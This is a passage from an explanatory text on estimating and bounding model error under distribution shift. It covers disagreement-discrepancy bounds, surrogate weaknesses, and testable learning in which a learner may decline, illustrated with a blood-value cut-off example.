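The guarantee depends on the assumption about the critic, which Rosenfeld and Garg note is equivalent to the limit itself apart from sampling error. The limit held in 99% of their tests, but those tests also used published shifts, so the reference-class problem applies here too. They could, however, say in advance where the assumption was likely to fail. When training makes familiar and new inputs look alike, a critic has trouble disagreeing on the new inputs without also disagreeing on the familiar ones. In networks trained this way, the critic using class scores gave a valid limit only 75% of the time.

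Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found another weakness in existing methods. Computers can't directly maximise the number of disagreements, so these methods maximise a smoother substitute. They prove that even perfectly maximising the substitute can miss the largest disagreement, which makes the error limit too low. Their replacement found a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the cases they tested and was clearly more robust on new data that an adversary had chosen.

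### Learners that can decline

In *testable learning with distribution shift*, a learner may refuse to produce a model. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, give it labelled training examples and unlabelled new inputs. It must meet two conditions, each with high probability:

- If it accepts, its model's error on the new inputs is below a chosen level.
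- If the new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

The simplest version assumes that one rule from a known family gives the right answer on both familiar and new inputs, but assumes nothing about how the new inputs are distributed.

Suppose the rule is a cut-off on one blood value, and the training data show that the cut-off lies between 4.9 and 5.1. All cut-offs in that range agree on a patient at 3, and they also agree on a patient at 8. The learner accepts if less than 1% of new patients fall between 4.9 and 5.1, and declines otherwise. If it accepts, its error is below 1%. Klivans and colleagues call the uncertain range the *disagreement region*. Outside it, all the rules that fit the training data agree, and in this setting their agreement shows that they are right.

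Another of their methods compares averages of the familiar and new inputs, including averages of products of several features, and declines if any differ too much. With 100 features and products of up to four, that means about 4.6 million averages. The methods cover families such as cut-offs on weighted sums and small decision trees, with training inputs that follow simple distributions, but they don't cover large neural networks. For some other families, Klivans and colleagues prove that the running time must grow exponentially with the number of features.

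If no rule fits both data sets perfectly, the guarantee weakens, because the error limit then includes a term for the combined error of the best single rule on both. Klivans and colleagues prove that such a term is unavoidable. If the new hospital's true cut-off were 4.5, the learner might accept the new data and be wrong about everyone between 4.5 and 4.9. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, notes that this term generally can't be estimated without labels from the new data, but shows how to remove a different term. With no shift and a best rule that errs 5% of the time, earlier guarantees allowed an error of about 15%, and his allows about 10%.

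A learner can also meet the second condition and still be of little use, because the condition only requires it to accept when the two distributions are identical. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives learners that must also accept in some cases where the inputs are only moderately close to those expected. Other learners decline individual inputs instead of rejecting the whole data set. This suits a backup system better because a person can take over only the declined cases.
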